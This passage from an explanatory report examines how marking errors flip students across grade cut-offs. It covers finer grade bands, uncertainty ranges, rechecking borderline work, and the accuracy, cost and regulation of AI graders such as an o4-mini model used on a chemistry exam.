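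Only 29% of the pupils in that year group who missed a C retook the exam within two years, and 45% of those who did succeeded. Machin and colleagues found that pupils who just missed the grade had a narrower choice of institutions and courses the following year, and that a significant minority did not recover from this setback during the three years of the study.

The harm a flip does depends on what people do with the grade, so a school can't judge it from the flip rate alone. Wisconsin's dropout labels had no clear effect on graduation, and Machin and colleagues cite an American study in which narrowly passing a high school exit exam did not raise earnings.

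### Publishing the score with its uncertainty

Pupils and schools in the English study knew the exact marks, but the colleges that pupils moved to did not routinely receive them. A college that saw only a D couldn't tell a pupil with 179 marks from one with 155. Machin and colleagues mention theoretical work by the economist Robert Costrell showing that better information about the underlying marks can make people better off by making the threshold matter less.

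Ofqual has considered replacing a grade B with a result such as "173 [+/- 4]". This would remind universities and employers that the mark is uncertain. Sherwood supports the idea. In his example, a student with 54 ± 4 is practically indistinguishable from one with 56 ± 4, although a cut-off at 55 would put them in different grades.

The "± 4" needs a definition. If markers' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, about 68% of marks fall within 4 of the definitive mark. If the standard deviation is 2, about 95% do. The range should also account for other important sources of error, such as the choice of questions. For an automated grader, a range calculated only from repeated runs would be too narrow, because the grader can make the same mistake every time.

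Publishing scores instead of grades doesn't remove the need for cut-offs. A university with limited places must still reject someone, and Ofqual expects that people who use the results would draw their own lines on any scale. When Ofqual consulted on whether to keep grades before reforming GCSEs in 2013, 84% of respondents wanted to keep them.

### Using more grade bands

Another option is to divide the scale more finely, so that each step matters less, but this puts more students near a cut-off. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and an error can shift a score by up to 2 points in either direction. With one cut-off at 50, an error could change the grades of students scoring from 48 to 52, or 4% of students. With nine cut-offs, at 10, 20 and so on up to 90, an error could change the grades of 36%.

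To compare the harm from a flip, suppose everyone treats a student as if she had the average score in her band. With a single cut-off, the two averages are 25 and 75, so a flip changes her apparent score by 50 points. With nine cut-offs, a flip changes it by 10 points.

| Cut-offs | Students exposed | Effect of one flip | Exposed students × effect, per 100 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 50 points | 200 |
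| 4 | 16% | 20 points | 320 |
| 9 | 36% | 10 points | 360 |
| 24 | 96% | 4 points | 384 |

If every score moved by exactly 2 points, up or down at random, about half of the exposed students would get a different grade. This would roughly halve every row's total but leave the comparison between rows the same.

By this measure, more bands increase the total effect but spread it over more people. Which scale is better depends on how harm grows with the size of the loss. If losing 50 points is five times as bad as losing 10, the single cut-off does less total harm. If it is 25 times as bad, because a large loss can end a student's education, the finer scale does less, with a total harm of 3,600 for nine cut-offs against 10,000 for one.

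More bands also give more information. With two bands, a student's score differs from her band's mean by 12.5 points on average. With ten, it differs by only 2.5. The chance of receiving the definitive grade falls as the bands get narrower, so a school that judged its grade scale only by that chance would overlook this benefit.

The calculation assumes that people treat neighbouring grades as similar. England already had eight GCSE pass grades in 2013, but colleges and employers attached special importance to the C. If they had continued to require a C, adding more grades would not have helped a pupil who just missed it.

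### When one mark is wider than another

The band calculation also assumes that each mark covers an equal range of quality. An automated grader may use marks unevenly, for example by hardly ever giving a 6. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical model that can estimate this unevenness. The researchers designed it to check LLMs that grade the answers of other LLMs.

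The model, called ordered logistic regression, assumes that the grader first places an answer on a continuous hidden scale. Cut-points divide this scale into marks, and the model estimates their positions from the data:

log-odds of a mark of j or lower = cⱼ − φ

Here φ is the answer's position on the hidden scale, and cⱼ is the cut-point above mark j. The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it happens to the probability that it doesn't.

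Suppose the cut-point between 5 and 6 is at 0, the one between 6 and 7 at 0.4, and the one between 7 and 8 at 2.4. A mark of 7 then covers five times as much of the scale as a mark of 6. An answer in the middle of the 6 range, at 0.2, has only a 10% chance of getting a 6. It has a 45% chance of a 5 or lower and a 45% chance of a 7 or higher. An answer in the middle of the 7 range has a 46% chance of a 7.

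If a school requires a 6 to pass, a small change to an answer near that cut-off could move its most likely mark from a fail to a 7. A margin of one mark therefore offers less protection where each mark covers a narrow range of answers. A school could use the estimated widths of these ranges to decide where to place a cut-off or which answers to check by hand.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate their method on simulated data, not on students' work, and the hidden scale has no natural unit. They also describe a common convention that treats a shift of up to about 0.18 in log-odds as negligible. A shift of that size would raise the chance of passing from 50% to 54.5% for an answer exactly at the cut-off, so an effect that is negligible on average can still matter to borderline students.

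### Sending borderline work to a second marker

A school can ask a second person to mark the work of students near a cut-off and average the two marks. As with a more reliable test, the gain is small for the students closest to the cut-off. If the markers' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 4 marks, a student whose definitive mark is 4 above the cut-off has an 84% chance of passing with one marker and a 92% chance with two. For a student only 1 mark above it, the chance rises from 60% to 64%.

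The rechecking workload grows with the number of cut-offs. In the earlier example, a school that rechecked every paper within 2 points of a cut-off would send 4% of its papers to a second marker if it had one cut-off and 36% if it had nine.

A school should recheck students on both sides of the cut-off, since rechecking only those who just failed would be unfair in another way. Machin and colleagues found that schools had no incentive to request reviews for pupils just above the line, because a review cost money and could lower the mark. After the reviews, unusually many pupils had marks at the cut-off for a C. Some pupils below the line had gained a grade, and most of those who had been lucky in the first marking kept theirs.

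In England, Ofqual tells exam boards to correct errors when they review marking, but not to replace one legitimate mark with another. Schools requested 389,730 GCSE reviews for summer 2025, covering 2.7% of entries for individual papers and other components, according to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level*. Tes, an education magazine, reports that reviewers found a marking error in 38.8% of the components reviewed that summer. This is not the error rate for all marking, because schools choose which work to submit.

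An automated grader could serve as the second marker. According to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*, Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, told MPs that AI was not ready to mark students' work alone because it makes mistakes and is hard to challenge. He said it could be used to detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking. A school that used AI this way would have to allow for any harshness or generosity in the AI's grading, since a consistently harsh grader would flag many papers that the first marker had graded correctly.

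### Letting the system defer to people

An automated grader can also mark most of the work and leave the doubtful cases to people. Deng and colleagues referred answers to people when repeated runs disagreed. Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025), in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, tried referring answers that the system had given low marks.

The study covered 296 students at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. The exam was worth 60 points and had 46 parts, including calculations, chemical equations and drawings. OpenAI's o4-mini model received an image of each exam page and the matching rubric page. Teaching assistants marked the same exams independently, and only their marks counted.

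The researchers set a threshold for each part of the exam, as a share of the available points. They accepted the model's mark if it was at or above the threshold, and otherwise treated the part as needing a human grader. The table compares three thresholds. Its last two columns give the shares of accepted marks that were below and above the human mark.

| Marks accepted | Share of parts graded by the model | MAE in points | Too low | Too high |
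|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.21 | 24% | 14% |
| At least half of the points | 47% | 0.18 | 11% | 25% |
| Full points only | 27% | 0.12 | 0% | 20% |

The strictest rule almost halved the average error, but people would still have had to grade 73% of the parts. The zero in the last row was guaranteed, because when the model gives full points, the human mark can't be higher, so the model can't have marked the student too low.

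The rules were much better at catching harsh marks than generous ones. The half-points rule reduced the accepted marks that were too low from 24% of all parts to about 5%, but reduced those that were too high only from 14% to about 12%. A student who passed because of a mark that was too high would have no reason to complain, so the error would probably go unnoticed.

Cvengros and Kortemeyer also tried sending surprising marks to a person. They estimated each student's ability and each part's difficulty from the model's marks, and used these to calculate the share of the points the student could be expected to get. A mark went to a person if it differed from the expected share by more than 50 percentage points, for example if the expected share was 80% and the model gave 25%. This rule accepted 85% of the marks, but the share of these that exactly matched the human mark stayed at 64%.

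None of these rules depends on how close a student's total is to the pass mark. Across repeated runs of the model, two totals for the same student typically differed by about 2.2 points, and 95% of the differences were no larger than 5.33. If totals were spread evenly from 0 to 60, a school that rechecked everyone within 5.33 points of a single pass mark would recheck about 18% of students. Averaging five runs would reduce the 95% limit to 2.39 points and the share to about 8%. Rechecking would catch only the flips caused by differences between runs.

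The savings would be modest. The researchers estimated that marking these students' work would cost about $2,250 by hand, and about $1,225 with the model if people still marked half of it. Scanning the exams took staff time worth another $1,400, though many departments already scan theirs.

### Who is responsible for the jump

On one view, the jump is a policy choice, because a school or government decides how many cut-offs there are, where they lie and what depends on them. Machin and colleagues similarly write that policymakers can choose what other information to provide about students and how much to invest in those who don't pass. The builder of a grading model can't make the change from fail to pass gradual, and replacing the fixed pass mark with a random one, as discussed earlier, would also be the school's decision.

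The other view is that the builder must still show that the model adds no avoidable error, even though the school chose the cut-off. If replacing a word with a synonym lowers an essay's score by 5 marks, a student who was well above the cut-off may get a lower grade.

A calculation shows how the two responsibilities combine. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and errors follow a bell curve. The share of students who get the wrong grade is then about 0.8% multiplied by the number of cut-offs and by the standard deviation of the errors in points. If careful human marking has a standard deviation of 2 points and the model has one of 3, about 1.6% of students per cut-off would get the wrong grade from human marking and about 2.4% from the model.

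| Cut-offs | Wrong grades with human marking | Wrong grades with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 9 | 14.4% | 21.5% |

The school's use of nine cut-offs instead of one multiplies the number of wrong grades by nine, whoever does the marking. With any number of cut-offs, the model's extra error increases that number by half. The school should therefore justify its grade scale, and the model's builder should justify the difference between the columns. Correcting the model's average harshness before applying the pass mark, as in the calibration tests described earlier, would remove part of the avoidable error.

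Ofqual's head, Bauckham, said in a July 2026 speech that legislation and regulation must make clear what AI may and may not do in the qualification system, as Dyson (2026) reports in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI used in educational assessment as high-risk and requires human oversight, as Cvengros and Kortemeyer note. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, but it sets no maximum flip rate. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for systems that evaluate students until 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
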